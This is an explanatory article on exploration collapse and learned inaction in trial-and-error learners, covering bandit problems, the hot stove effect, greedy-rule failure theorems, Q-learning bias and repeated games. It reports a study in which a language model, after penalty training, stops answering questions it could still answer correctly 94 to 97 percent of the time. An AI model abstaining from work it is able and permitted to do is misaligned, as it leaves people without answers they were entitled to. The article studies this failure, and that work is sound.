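# Exploration collapse and learned inaction in learning agents

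## Inaction as something an agent learns

Learned inaction is a failure of trial-and-error learning in which an agent settles on doing nothing, even though acting would bring it more reward. The agent can be anything that makes repeated choices and adjusts them based on the results, such as an animal, a person, a trading program or an AI system.

In each round of a game, an agent may place a bet or sit out. Sitting out pays nothing. The bet wins 50 cents three times in four and loses 50 cents otherwise, so it earns 25 cents on average. The agent does not know these odds, and it loses its first bet. Its average is now minus 50 cents for betting and zero for sitting out, so it sits out the next round. Sitting out leaves both averages unchanged, so the agent never bets again. Over a thousand rounds, that one loss costs it about 250 dollars in expected winnings.

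The case is adapted from Foster and Rakhlin's *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), where every payoff is half a unit higher. In their version, a safe option always pays 1/2 and a risky one pays 1 with probability 3/4. They point out that a learner that tries each option once and then always takes the one with the better average has a one-in-four chance of immediately and permanently dropping the better option. When this happens, the learner has computed the risky option's average correctly, but from only one sample.

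### The learning loop

An agent of this kind goes round a loop. It finds itself in some situation, takes an action, receives a reward (a number, possibly negative), and revises something in the light of that number. Many agents revise an estimate of what each action is worth. Each new reward moves the estimate part of the way towards itself:

new estimate = old estimate + step × (reward − old estimate)

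If the step is one divided by the number of tries so far, the estimate is the average reward. Other agents directly adjust their policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Such an agent might lower its probability of betting from 0.50 to 0.45 after a loss. In both cases, the new information is about the action the agent took. An agent follows the greedy rule if it always takes the action with the best estimate so far and never experiments on purpose.

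The betting game belongs to the simplest class of learning problems, called bandits after the "one-armed bandits" (slot machines) of casinos. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, in which an agent chooses from a fixed set of options over a number of rounds. Each option's rewards follow their own fixed odds, which the agent does not know, and after each round the agent sees only the reward from the option it chose. For example, a news site that picks a headline to show a visitor learns whether the visitor clicked on it, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one.

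Slivkins also gives an example in which the agent cannot get trapped this way. An investor puts a dollar into one stock each morning and sees the price changes of all the stocks that evening. If she drops a stock after one bad day, she still finds out how it does afterwards and can go back to it. The bettor gets trapped because he can learn about betting only by betting. Foster and Rakhlin identify the same cause, noting that the greedy rule would work well enough if every option's payoff were visible in every round.

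An agent that wrongly gives up a bet is more likely to stay away from it if the alternative is doing nothing than if it is another bet. An agent that switches to another bet may hit a bad run, see its average fall below the old one's, and switch back. Doing nothing has a known reward of zero, so nothing that happens while the agent sits out can push it back towards the bet. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) describes this structure, with one option that has a fixed reward and another with unknown odds, and notes that a misleading start can lead the agent to choose the worse option for ever. This is called incomplete learning, which means that the agent has a positive probability of trying the best option only finitely many times. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) examines a related bias called the hot stove effect. Agents go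 back to options they overrate and discover the error, but they avoid options they underrate, so those errors last.

A bandit round ends once the reward arrives, but in a many-step task each action also changes the situation the agent faces next, and the reward may come long after the action that earned it. Foster and Rakhlin treat the bandit as the special case with one situation and one step, and use a combination lock to show how much harder exploration becomes with more situations and steps. At every step of the lock, one of two actions leads onward and the other ends the attempt, and only the last step gives a reward. An agent that picks at random gets through a lock of 20 steps about once in a million attempts. An occasional random bet would be enough for the agent to recover in the betting game, but occasional random actions are close to useless here. If every step also carries a small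 penalty, almost every attempt ends with a total reward below zero, while an agent that never starts gets zero.

### Collapse, learned inaction and justified inaction

An idle action, such as standing still, abstaining from a question, sitting out a round or stopping early, leaves things as they are and brings a reward the agent knows, usually zero. Exploration collapse is a failure in which an agent stops trying alternatives to its current behaviour, whatever that behaviour is. Learned inaction is the form of exploration collapse in which the agent settles on the idle action even though acting would earn more reward.

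The wider term is necessary because an agent can collapse while it is still active and earning rewards. In *APEX*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a language-model agent in a five-by-five maze of rooms for 20 attempts of 10 steps each. The agent used Reflexion, a method in which the model writes notes on each attempt and reads them before the next. It found a route to a 40-point reward and kept repeating it, so it never found the room worth 80 points. The same model without notes wandered more and occasionally found that room.

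The agent with notes still had the higher average, and it also finished with better scores than the model without notes in all nine text-adventure games. So it did learn, but it stopped exploring. Li and colleagues also found that the agent with notes had a lower best score in two of the three games where they compared peaks. This is weaker evidence than the maze, since an erratic player will often have higher peaks than a steady one even if neither is exploring. The record of which rooms the agent visited is stronger evidence because it shows the narrowing directly.

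Doing nothing can also be correct. If the odds of the opening bet are reversed, so that it wins only one time in four, it loses an average of 25 cents a round. An agent that tries this bet for a while and then stops betting has learned correctly.

For question answering, the exact condition is easy to derive. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, study a scoring rule that gives +1 for a correct answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering earns $p - \lambda(1-p)$ on average, which is above zero only when

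$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. With $\lambda = 4.5$, a value used in the simulations, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 82 percent. Abstaining at 70 percent is then the correct choice, even if it looks overcautious.

That calculation treats each question as a one-off. If the agent will face the same choice again, an action that loses money can be worth taking for the information. The definition of justified inaction therefore requires that acting have a negative expected value even after counting the value of what the agent would learn.

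Suppose a bet is either the good one (wins three times in four) or the bad one (wins once in four), and the agent puts the chance of the good one at 40 percent. A single bet loses 5 cents on average, so the agent should sit out if only one round remains. If 101 rounds remain, it should bet, because even a simple plan of betting once and continuing only after a win makes money on average. The first bet costs 5 cents on average, but the agent wins it 45 percent of the time. A win raises the chance of the good bet to two in three, which makes each of the hundred remaining rounds worth a little over 8 cents, so the plan earns about $3.70 on average. The agent should even bet a second time after losing the first. That second bet costs 16 cents on average, but the agent has about a one in three chance of winning it, and a win would return its estimate to 40 percent with nearly a hundred rounds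 left to play.

The definition judges the agent by what it had reason to believe, so inaction can be justified even when acting would have been better. An agent that has already lost and has one round left is justified in sitting out, even if the bet was good all along. It would be harsh to call this bad luck a failure of learning. Sitting out becomes harder to justify as the number of remaining rounds increases, so the results of an experiment on learned inaction mean little unless we know how many rounds the agent had left and whether it knew that number.

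### Lookalikes

An agent that does nothing may have learned to do nothing, or it may be unable to do the task. Che and colleagues separated these explanations in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained it under the scoring rule above on a mix of questions chosen so that answering all of them loses points, then tested it on 500 other questions of a kind it was good at. In all three runs, the median probability that it would answer one of these questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the experimenters forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time, so it had stopped answering questions that it could still answer correctly.

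An agent may also hold back because of its instructions. A rule such as "place no trade without approval" produces inaction without any learning, and the inaction should end when the rule is removed. Simply offering the option to abstain can also produce inaction. Che and colleagues gave a larger model of the same family, with 7 billion parameters, questions that it was able to answer. It answered 91 percent of them without an option to abstain and 51 percent with one. The model had not yet undergone the penalty training, so a run of bad results cannot explain the drop. This result comes from one model and one format, but it is a reason not to assume that an agent's caution was learned from earlier failure.

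Networks can also lose plasticity, meaning that further training improves them less effectively than it would improve a freshly initialised copy (*AltNet*, 2025). *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes two forms of this loss, failure to fit new data and failure to generalise to unseen inputs. In such networks, some units may stop responding to any input, the weights may grow very large, or the internal features may shrink to a few dimensions. These problems don't always occur together, and *AltNet* treats the root cause as unknown.

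Learned inaction stops an agent from collecting data, although it would still learn from new data if it had any. This differs from loss of plasticity, where a network may keep acting and collecting data but learn little from it.

One variety, primacy bias, resembles the bettor's problem in that early results carry too much weight. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how a network trains too often on its earliest experiences, because the store of past experience fills up gradually and the early entries have more chances to be sampled. But primacy bias comes from overusing old data, while the bettor's problem is a lack of new data. A standard remedy for primacy bias is to reset the last layers of the network and keep the stored experience. This would do little for the bettor, whose only stored experience is one lost bet.

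Noise makes it harder to tell why an agent has stopped improving. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three simulated control tasks and added random disturbances to their observations and actions. The noise could speed up the loss of plasticity on harder tasks and help preserve plasticity on easier ones. In the most difficult noisy settings, the main problem was instability in the procedure that updates the agent's value estimates from one another. An agent that stops improving in a noisy environment may therefore have a fault unrelated to avoidance or loss of plasticity.

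### How a language model could learn to do nothing

A language model can learn in two ways. Training changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the change persists in every later conversation. The model can also learn with its weights fixed, from a record of events in its prompt or in a memory that it reads before acting. It loses what it learned this way if somebody deletes the record.

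Che and colleagues' silent model learned in the first way, and the maze agent of Li and colleagues in the second. Either way of learning could in principle lead to inaction. A penalty in training can make abstaining a habit, and notes about failed attempts can make stopping look like the sensible next move. But a log in which an agent tries, fails and gives up is not enough to show learned inaction. The task may have been beyond the agent, its instructions may have favoured stopping, or stopping may have been the best use of the remaining rounds. Stopping counts as learned inaction only if it is caused by the agent's own bad results and happens while the agent is still able and free to act and would still benefit from acting.

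## Options dropped after early losses and never retried

The bettor in the opening example drops a good bet after one loss and never learns that it was good. In 2001 Denrell and March named this pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. In papers from 2005 and 2007, Denrell used the effect to explain behaviour that looks like prejudice or timidity. People may think poorly of outsiders because they avoid them after one bad meeting, and they may seem averse to risk because a risky option is more likely than a safe one to start badly and be dropped. In both explanations, people draw fair conclusions from their experiences, but which experiences they have depends on what they concluded earlier.

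Denrell cites several kinds of evidence, including laboratory experiments on risk taking, research on why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, and field data on the risks that company executives take. The same effect occurs collectively among buyers who rely on online reviews. They avoid a product with bad reviews, so few people write new ones, and an unfairly low rating lasts longer than an unfairly high one.

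### Sampling less is enough

The bettor stops betting, so his error is permanent. Denrell's 2024 paper proves that even without stopping, taking fewer samples after a bad start than after a good one is enough to produce a bias. For example, a firm might hire fewer graduates from a university after its first recruits from there disappoint.

Suppose an option's payoffs follow a bell curve with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner takes two samples. If their average is positive, it takes ten more; otherwise, it takes one more. It then averages all its samples.

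If the first two samples average +1, they add up to 2. The ten new samples add nothing on average, so the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, a single new sample leaves an expected final average of −2/3, so two-thirds of the initial error remains, compared with one-sixth after the lucky start.

Lucky and unlucky starts are equally likely, and the average of two samples lies 0.564 away from zero on average. The expected final average is therefore

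$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.564)\left(\tfrac{2}{12}\right)-\tfrac{1}{2}(0.564)\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)=-0.141,$$

although the true mean is 0. About 59 percent of such learners end with a negative average.

For a true mean of 0, Denrell's general formula for the expected final average amounts to

$$-\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k}{2\pi}}\left(\frac{1}{k+l}-\frac{1}{k+h}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{k}{2}\left(\frac{c}{\sigma}\right)^{2}\right).$$

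Here $k$ is the number of first samples and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single payoff. The learner takes $h$ more samples if its first average is above the cut-off $c$, and $l$ more if not.

The bias grows in proportion to the noise, so a standard deviation of 5 gives −0.705. If the learner stops sampling after a bad start ($l=0$), the bias is −0.235 instead of −0.141, so one extra sample removes 40 percent of the bias. If the learner cuts back only when its first average is below −1, the bias shrinks to −0.052. The bias becomes positive if the learner samples more after a bad start than after a good one.

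Denrell proves the direction of the bias for any payoff distribution and any sampling rule that takes more samples after better early payoffs. Giving extra weight to recent payoffs does not remove the bias. It fades as samples accumulate, so a learner that only samples an option less often eventually recovers, while one that stops sampling it keeps its last estimate permanently.

A learner that takes a plain average of only three samples trusts them too much. A Bayesian learner instead starts with a prior, a probability distribution over how good the option might be, and moves away from it only as far as the amount of evidence warrants. Denrell shows that the bias then disappears on average. Whatever the sampling plan, the mean belief across many such learners equals the mean of the prior, because a rational learner that could foresee its belief falling would have lowered it already.

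Even so, most Bayesian learners end up pessimistic. Denrell simulated learners who follow the same sampling plan, with options whose true means are normally distributed around zero with a variance of 1. The share of learners who ended with a negative belief was 53.4 percent when individual payoffs also had a variance of 1, and 57.7 percent when they had a variance of 5. The average belief can still be unbiased because the pessimists have mostly taken few samples and hold mild beliefs, while the optimists have mostly taken many and hold stronger ones.

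Whether a learner acts or sits out depends on whether it expects a gain or a loss, not on how large it expects that gain or loss to be. If each of these learners had one round left and could sit it out for a payoff of zero, about 58 percent would do so in the noisier case, although only half of the options are worth less than zero. All of those who sat out would be justified under the definition in the previous section. A group of learners can therefore abstain too often even if each one reasons flawlessly, so the number of abstainers alone cannot show that their reasoning is faulty.

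### The chance of quitting a good bet for good

The important figure for a learner that can quit is how often it quits a good option, which can be calculated exactly for a simple bet. The bet wins 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 1 with probability 0.4, so it earns 0.2 a round on average, while sitting out earns 0. The learner keeps a running total of its winnings and quits the first time the total falls below zero. This is the greedy rule, with ties going to the bet.

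Probability theorists call this a gambler's-ruin problem, although this gambler walks away with money in his pocket. Let $r$ be the probability that the total ever reaches −1. With probability 0.4 the learner loses the first round and quits at once. With probability 0.6 it wins and stands at +1. To reach −1 from there, the total must at some point fall one step to 0, and later fall one more step to −1. Each of these falls has the same probability $r$, because the odds are the same at every level. Therefore

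$$r = 0.4 + 0.6\,r^2.$$

This equation has two solutions, $r=1$ and $r=2/3$, and the second is the correct one. To see why, let $r_n$ be the probability of quitting within the first $n$ rounds. Then $r_0=0$, and by the same reasoning $r_{n+1}$ is at most $0.4+0.6\,r_n^2$. If $r_n$ is at most 2/3, then $r_{n+1}$ is at most $0.4+0.6\times\frac{4}{9}=\frac{2}{3}$. So $r_n$ never exceeds 2/3, which rules out $r=1$. For any even-money bet in the learner's favour, the same steps show that $r$ is the chance of losing divided by the chance of winning.

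This learner quits a clearly good bet about 67 percent of the time. Losing the first round accounts for 40 of those percentage points, and the rest come from runs in which it wins at first but falls behind later.

A more patient learner might quit only at a net loss of 5. To get there, the total must reach a new low five times, so the probability of quitting is $(2/3)^5$, or about 13 percent. For a net loss of 10, it is $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 1.7 percent.

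A learner with a higher threshold loses more when the bet is bad. If the odds are reversed, so that the bet wins only 40 percent of the time, a learner with any of these thresholds is certain to quit eventually, and by then it has lost exactly its threshold.

| Quits at a net loss of | Chance of quitting the good bet | Average rounds before quitting the bad bet | Loss on the bad bet |
|---|---|---|---|
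| 1 | 67% | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 13% | 25 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 50 | 10 |

Each extra unit of patience loses the learner one more unit if the bet is bad and cuts the chance of wrongly quitting by a third if it is good. A learner that expects $T$ rounds and thinks the two versions equally likely should therefore choose the threshold $b$ that minimizes roughly $0.2\,T\,(2/3)^b + b$. The best threshold is about 5 for 100 rounds, 11 for 1,000 rounds and 16 or 17 for 10,000 rounds. It grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so a much longer task requires only a little more patience, but no fixed threshold is enough for every length.

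### Failure theorems for greedy learners

Researchers had known for decades that the greedy rule fails in simple cases like this one, but they had no general theorem. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) provides one. In its setting, which resembles a shopping website, customers arrive one at a time, read every earlier review, choose one of two products and leave a review. Each customer wants the better product and has no reason to experiment for the benefit of later customers. Because they all use the same reviews, together they behave like a single learner that never tries a product just to learn about it.

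The model allows customers to differ in temperament. If a product has $n$ reviews with an average of $m$, a customer may value it at anything from $m-\sqrt{\eta/n}$ to $m+\sqrt{\eta/n}$, and a larger $\eta$ (eta) widens this range. With $\eta=0$, every customer goes by the average, which is the greedy rule. With $\eta=1$ and 25 reviews, a customer may value the product up to 0.2 above or below its average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

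The main theorem shows that, for a given pair of products and a given set of starting reviews, the probability that no customer ever picks the better product is at least $e^{-O(\eta)}$. This probability can shrink exponentially as $\eta$ grows, but it does not shrink as more customers arrive. Never picking the better product is a stronger failure than incomplete learning, which allows a finite number of tries.

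The standard measure of the lost reward is regret, the expected shortfall compared with always choosing the better option. If the products differ by $\Delta$ in average reward and $T$ customers arrive, the regret is at least $\Delta$ times $T$ times the failure probability. Regret therefore grows in proportion to $T$, whereas the best bandit algorithms keep it to the order of $\log T$.

The proof combines two unlucky events. The better product's starting reviews are so poor that its average is below some level, and the worse product's average never drops to that level, however many reviews it collects. If the gap between the two averages is wide enough, no customer within the permitted range of temperaments will switch to the better product. The two products' reviews are independent, so the probabilities of the two events multiply, and neither falls to zero as $T$ grows.

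Replacing the worse product with an idle action makes failure more likely, because an idle action never does worse than the learner expects. Failure then requires only the bad start, which is why the learner in the betting example fails so often.

Banihashem and colleagues also show how slowly extra starting data reduces the risk of failure for plain greedy customers. Failure can occur when the better product's starting reviews are only slightly worse than its rival's. This is much more likely than every starting review being a zero, which has a probability of less than one in $10^{30}$ for a product with an even chance of success and 100 starting reviews. When the products are close in quality, the failure probability falls no faster than $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, where $N_0$ is the number of starting reviews for each, so quadrupling the starting data may only halve the risk. The theorem does not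 specify the constants, so it gives the rate at which the risk falls but not the risk itself.

Pessimism does not help. A pessimistic customer values each product at the bottom of its range, which lowers the neglected product's value more because the range is wider for a product with few reviews. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the lower bound for greedy customers also holds for pessimistic ones. This is true for any degree of pessimism, even if it differs between customers, provided the starting data is large enough relative to the most pessimistic among them.

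Optimists value each product at the top of its range, which favours the neglected one. If all $T$ customers are optimists, regret for a given pair of products is at most of the order of $T e^{-\Omega(\eta)} + \eta$, where $\Omega(\eta)$ means at least a constant times $\eta$. Setting $\eta$ in proportion to $\log T$ makes the first term negligible. A small share of optimists achieves almost as much. If a fraction $q$ of customers are optimists, only the last term changes, from $\eta$ to $\eta/q$. With one optimist in twenty, that term is twenty times larger, but it is still not multiplied by $T$. Once the optimists have tried the better product often enough, even the pessimists can see from the reviews that it is better.

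A single learner can get the same benefit by being optimistic in a random one in twenty of its own rounds, since the mathematics is the same whether the rounds belong to one learner or to many. But by the theorem, relying on mild optimism of a fixed size (a constant $\eta$) always leaves some chance of permanent failure.

### Where the greedy rule does well

All these failures depend on the learner getting no information about the option it neglects. If it learns about that option in some other way, the greedy rule can do well and even be optimal. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) describes a case that Bradt and colleagues solved in 1956. A learner knows that one treatment succeeds 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, but not which is which. A failure of the first treatment is then exactly as informative as a success of the second,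 so the learner gets equal information from either choice and loses nothing by always taking the one that looks better. The same holds for any two success rates that add up to 1.

Variety in the situations a learner faces can also take the place of deliberate exploration. A doctor who thinks a drug is worse for the typical patient may still prescribe it to an unusual one, and so keep learning about it. Banihashem and colleagues cite several proofs that the greedy rule works in such settings, but the proofs need strong assumptions, such as rewards that depend linearly on the patient's characteristics. The rule can also do well when there are very many options and a large number of them are nearly the best, because a learner stuck on one of those loses little reward. In 2025, Slivkins and co-authors gave broader conditions under which greedy learning succeeds or fails.

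A learner that isn't betting can get this kind of help only from the variety of bets on offer or from watching someone else play.

Time matters as well. The failure theorems describe what happens as the number of rounds grows without limit, but clinical trials and product launches end on a date. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, argue that continued exploration can cost more over such a period than an occasional permanent mistake. They study rules that always take the option with the highest score, where the score is

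$$\frac{\text{successes}+\alpha}{\text{tries}+\beta}.$$

With $\alpha=\beta=0$ this is the pure greedy rule. Positive values act like imaginary past results. With $\alpha=\beta=4$, for example, an option that fails on its first try still scores 0.8, and its score falls below one half only after five failures in a row.

The imaginary successes serve the same purpose as the threshold in the worked bet. Zhou and colleagues show that the chance of settling permanently on a worse option falls exponentially as $\alpha$ and $\beta$ grow in proportion, while the loss from giving poor options extra chances rises only linearly. They choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to suit the length of the task.

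In simulations with two options, 1,200 rounds and success rates picked at random, the rule calibrated in this way had an average regret of 4.11 successes, compared with 4.75 for the best of thirteen established methods. Across 24 combinations of settings, the calibrated rule beat the strongest competitor by an average of 13.5 percent.

In the same 1,200-round simulation, the pure greedy rule's regret was about ten times as high, at 42.5. Over 3,200 rounds it rose to 112, close to the proportional growth that the theorems predict. Jacko found a similar result by exact calculation instead of simulation. He compared designs for trials of between 120 and 2,400 patients in four scenarios, each with a gap of 20 percentage points between the treatments. The greedy designs were among the worst in all four because they committed too early, often to the wrong treatment.

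There is a range in which Zhou and colleagues' analysis does favour the pure rule. For two options with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, their formula puts the upper end of this range at

$$\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

rounds. This comes to 6 rounds for success rates of 60 and 40 percent, and about 625 rounds for 51 and 49 percent. These numbers are a rough guide, since they come from an upper bound on regret that is most accurate when $\alpha$ is large. But they make sense, because it takes about that many rounds to tell the two options apart. Pure greed is best mainly when the task is too short for the learner to find out much anyway.

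A regret curve that stays flat for a few thousand rounds is poor evidence that a learner never gets stuck. In the simulations, fixed values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ leave some chance of permanent failure, so regret must eventually grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The plotted curves still look flat over 5,000 rounds because failures are so rare that they have added little regret by then.

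### When quitting is the best plan

Even the best possible learner may give up on a good option for ever. This can happen in the worked bet, which is equally likely to be the good version (60 percent wins) or the bad one (40 percent wins), if there is no last round and each round counts for 1 percent less than the one before. Economists call this discounting, and it may reflect impatience or a 1 percent chance that the game ends after any round.

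Playing the good version for ever is worth $0.2/0.01=20$, and playing the bad version for ever is worth −20. A learner that quits at a net loss of $b$ gives up whatever lies beyond that point. The ruin argument with discounting gives the share of the total value that it gives up, $0.637^b$ for the good version and $0.956^b$ for the bad one. Averaged over the two versions, the plan is worth

$$10\,(0.956^b-0.637^b).$$

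The value peaks at about 6.9 when $b=6$. Quitting at the first net loss is worth only 3.2, and a learner that knew from the start which version it faced would earn 10.

No other plan can beat quitting at a net loss of 6. The difference between wins and losses contains all the evidence about which version the learner faces, and because discounting is constant, the time already elapsed doesn't affect the decision. So the optimal learner gives up the good version with probability $(2/3)^6$, or about 9 percent, and never finds out that the bet was good. Stopping is still the right decision, because by then the chance that the bet is good has fallen to about 8 percent, which is too low to justify gathering more evidence.

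The optimal learner is also more persistent than many people would be. At a net loss of 5, the chance that the bet is good is below 12 percent, and the next bet loses 0.15 on average. It still bets, because a recovery would lead to many profitable rounds.

If each round counts for only 0.1 percent less than the one before, the best threshold rises to 11 and the chance of giving up the good bet falls to 1.2 percent. That chance approaches zero as the discount per round approaches zero.

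Jacko's survey reports results by Kelly from 1981 that describe the same transition for two unknown options. With discounting, the optimal learner first gathers information, then gradually shifts towards the option that looks better, and finally chooses one option for ever. As discounting vanishes, and under a technical condition on the prior, the optimal rule approaches choosing the option with the fewest failures so far and breaking ties in favour of the one with more successes. As long as both options sometimes fail, the current favourite eventually collects enough failures to send the learner back to the other one. The learner therefore never drops either option for good and identifies the better one with certainty, which statisticians call complete learning.

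A rule can achieve complete learning and still often choose the worse option. The least-failures rule keeps the two options' failure counts nearly equal indefinitely. If the options succeed 70 and 50 percent of the time, it chooses the worse one in 37.5 percent of rounds, even long after the results have made clear which is better. Jacko found that a version of this rule explores too much in trials of realistic length. The methods with the lowest regret keep trying the worse option, but less and less often.

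Incomplete learning is therefore a poor test of whether something has gone wrong, since an optimal learner with any fixed discount rate also shows it. How often a learner abandons a good option is more informative. In the example with 1 percent discounting, a learner that gives up the good bet 9 percent of the time is doing as well as possible, while one that gives it up 67 percent of the time loses more than half of the value it could have obtained.

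Seeing a single learner quit is not enough to tell which kind it is. Estimating the rate of quitting requires many learners, or many runs of the same one.

### Undervalued actions in Q-learning

In tasks with many steps, the way a learner calculates its estimates can also lead it to undervalue an option. Q-learning, a common method for such tasks, keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the total future reward for each action in each situation. After every step, it moves the estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the highest Q-value in the next situation.

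The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If eight actions all have a true value of zero, some estimates will be above zero by chance, and the learner takes the largest. Double Q-learning corrects for this by using one set of estimates to pick the best action and another to value it. This removes the overestimation but can leave the values too low.

In *Maxmin Q-learning*, Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) built a small task to show when each error does harm. Every attempt starts in a situation A with two actions. Going right ends the attempt with a reward of 0, so it is an idle action. Going left leads to a situation B with eight actions, each of which ends the attempt with a random reward within 1 of an average $\mu$. The learner should go left if $\mu$ is positive and right if it is negative.

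In the plotted runs $\mu$ was either +0.1 or −0.1, though the paper's text gives +1 and −1. When $\mu$ was positive, ordinary Q-learning found the right policy fastest because its overestimates drew it towards B, while Double Q-learning undervalued B and settled on a worse policy. When $\mu$ was negative, both methods found the right policy, and Double Q-learning was faster. A downward bias therefore helps when acting is a mistake but hurts when acting is the better choice, and a designer may not know which is true when choosing a method.

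Lan and colleagues propose a method with an adjustable bias, which keeps $N$ separate estimates of each action's value and uses the lowest to compute the target. They derive a formula for the bias when all actions have equal true value and the estimates have independent errors spread evenly between $-\tau$ and $+\tau$. For eight actions and no discounting, it gives an overestimate of $0.78\tau$ with one estimate per action and $0.40\tau$ with two, and an underestimate of $0.06\tau$ with four and $0.44\tau$ with eight. In the task with positive $\mu$, the method made progress towards the right policy with two, four, six and eight estimates, though more slowly than ordinary Q-learning. So a moderate downward bias delayed learning there but didn't prevent it.

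All the learners in this task took a random action one time in ten, so even one that preferred the idle action entered B in about 5 percent of its attempts. Double Q-learning still settled on the worse policy when B was worth entering. Random bets would correct the bettor's estimates because he averages in each new result unchanged, but random tries help much less if the learner's update rule turns the results into estimates that are too low.

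## Withdrawal in repeated games

The bettor in the opening example faces the same odds whether he plays or not, so if he ever goes back to the bet, it will still win three times in four. But when the payoff depends on a partner who is also learning, that partner may stop turning up after being left waiting a few times, and the agent then has no game to return to.

### Two traders

Ana and Ben live in different villages and can meet at a market halfway. The trip costs each of them 1. If both come, they trade, and each is 2 better off after paying for the trip. A trader who comes alone loses 1. Staying at home is the idle action and pays 0. If Ben comes with probability $p$, a trip is worth

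$$2p-(1-p)=3p-1$$

to Ana on average, so she should go if he comes more than one time in three.

Each trader keeps a running total of earnings from past trips and goes to market unless that total is below zero. On the first day, Ben's cart breaks down.

| Day | Ana | Ben | Ana's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | goes | cart breaks down | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | stays at home | goes | −1 | −1 |
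| 3 onwards | stays at home | stays at home | −1 | −1 |

One broken cart ends a trade worth 4 a day to the pair. On day 2 Ana is wrong to expect a wasted trip, since Ben is on his way, but from day 3 she is right. Her low opinion of the market becomes true because she acts on it, unlike the bettor's low opinion of his bet, which stays false forever.

A later accident would do less harm. After one successful day each trader has a total of 2, and it takes three wasted trips to push that below zero. Suppose each cart breaks down on 10 percent of days, independently of the other. A trader whose partner never gives up would quit for good about 10 percent of the time, nearly always after a wasted first trip. If both traders can give up, trade ends about 18 percent of the time, because a wasted first trip by either one is usually enough to end it.

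Random exploration also works less well with two learners, because Ana and Ben have to try going to market on the same day. If each goes on a random 5 percent of days, they meet about once in 400 days. A random trip loses 0.85 on average, so exploring mostly teaches them to stay at home.

Exploration that fades over time does even worse. A bettor who makes a random bet with probability $1/t$ on day $t$ makes infinitely many, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Two traders who each explore at that rate meet on day $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges to about 1.64, they meet fewer than two times on average. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, a review of how players learn in games, use the same two sums to explain why players who get a move only when someone else experiments may never experiment enough themselves.

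One persistent trader can restore trade. If Ana goes every day while Ben goes on a random 5 percent of days, she wastes 19 trips on average before he appears. That success raises his total from −1 to 1, so he goes every day from then on, and about ten days of trade make up for her wasted trips. Under the greedy rule, she would have stayed home throughout.

### Beliefs that nobody tests

When both traders stay at home, each is doing the best they can given what the other does, and each correctly expects the other to stay at home. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. A player can also stay out because of a false belief.

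Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, describe a game between a peasant and a dictator. The peasant can eat his seed corn, which gives him 1 unit and the dictator nothing, or plant it and grow 4 units. If he plants, the dictator takes either everything or 1 unit, which leaves him with 3. Suppose a law binds the dictator to the low tax, but the peasant thinks there is a 70 percent chance that she will take everything. He values planting at 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, less than the 1 he gets from eating, so he eats the corn. Because he didn't plant, he learns nothing about how she taxes a harvest, and he eats the corn again the next season. Each season he loses 2 units and the dictator loses 1, compared with what they would get if he planted.

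Fudenberg and Levine (1993) named and defined this situation in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens along the path of play. They can be wrong about moves that nobody makes, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires correct beliefs about those moves too.

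The opposite error corrects itself. In another version of the game, the dictator taxes heavily only in wartime. An adviser notices that high taxes bring in 4 and low taxes 1, and recommends high taxes all the time. The peasant stops planting, revenue falls to zero, and the dictator discovers the mistake. In the hot stove effect, too, experience tends to correct overestimates while underestimates persist.

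Even real experiments can mislead if only one party runs them. Fudenberg and Levine imagine an agency that sets policy for two countries and has both grant monopolies to a foreign investor. A unit of investment is worth 3 in total under monopoly and 4 under competition, but the investor's own share is larger under monopoly. Occasionally one country refuses to grant a monopoly, and the investor moves everything to the other. The agency's data therefore show a value of 0 without a monopoly and 3.3 on average with one. If both countries ended their monopolies together, the investor would stay and each country's investment would be worth 4. Ana has the same difficulty, since by going alone she learns correctly what lone trips are worth but not what would happen if Ben came too.

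Some evidence that people withdraw too early comes from the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. Continuing doubles the total payoff, but a player who continues gets less if the other then stops. If players reasoned backwards from the last move, they would stop at once. Fewer than 3 percent of laboratory players do, but many still stop too soon. Fudenberg and Levine calculate that the losses from stopping too soon are seven times what generous players give away at the end. Players who stop too soon could discover their losses only by trying another move. This is good evidence that stopping early leads to losses that are hard to see, but it does not show that the players had learned from earlier losses to stop.

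Patience helps when beliefs are false. A peasant who expects many more seasons should plant once to find out about the tax, since doing so loses at most 1. But patience does not get the traders out of their trap, because their beliefs are correct.

### Waiting for others to explore

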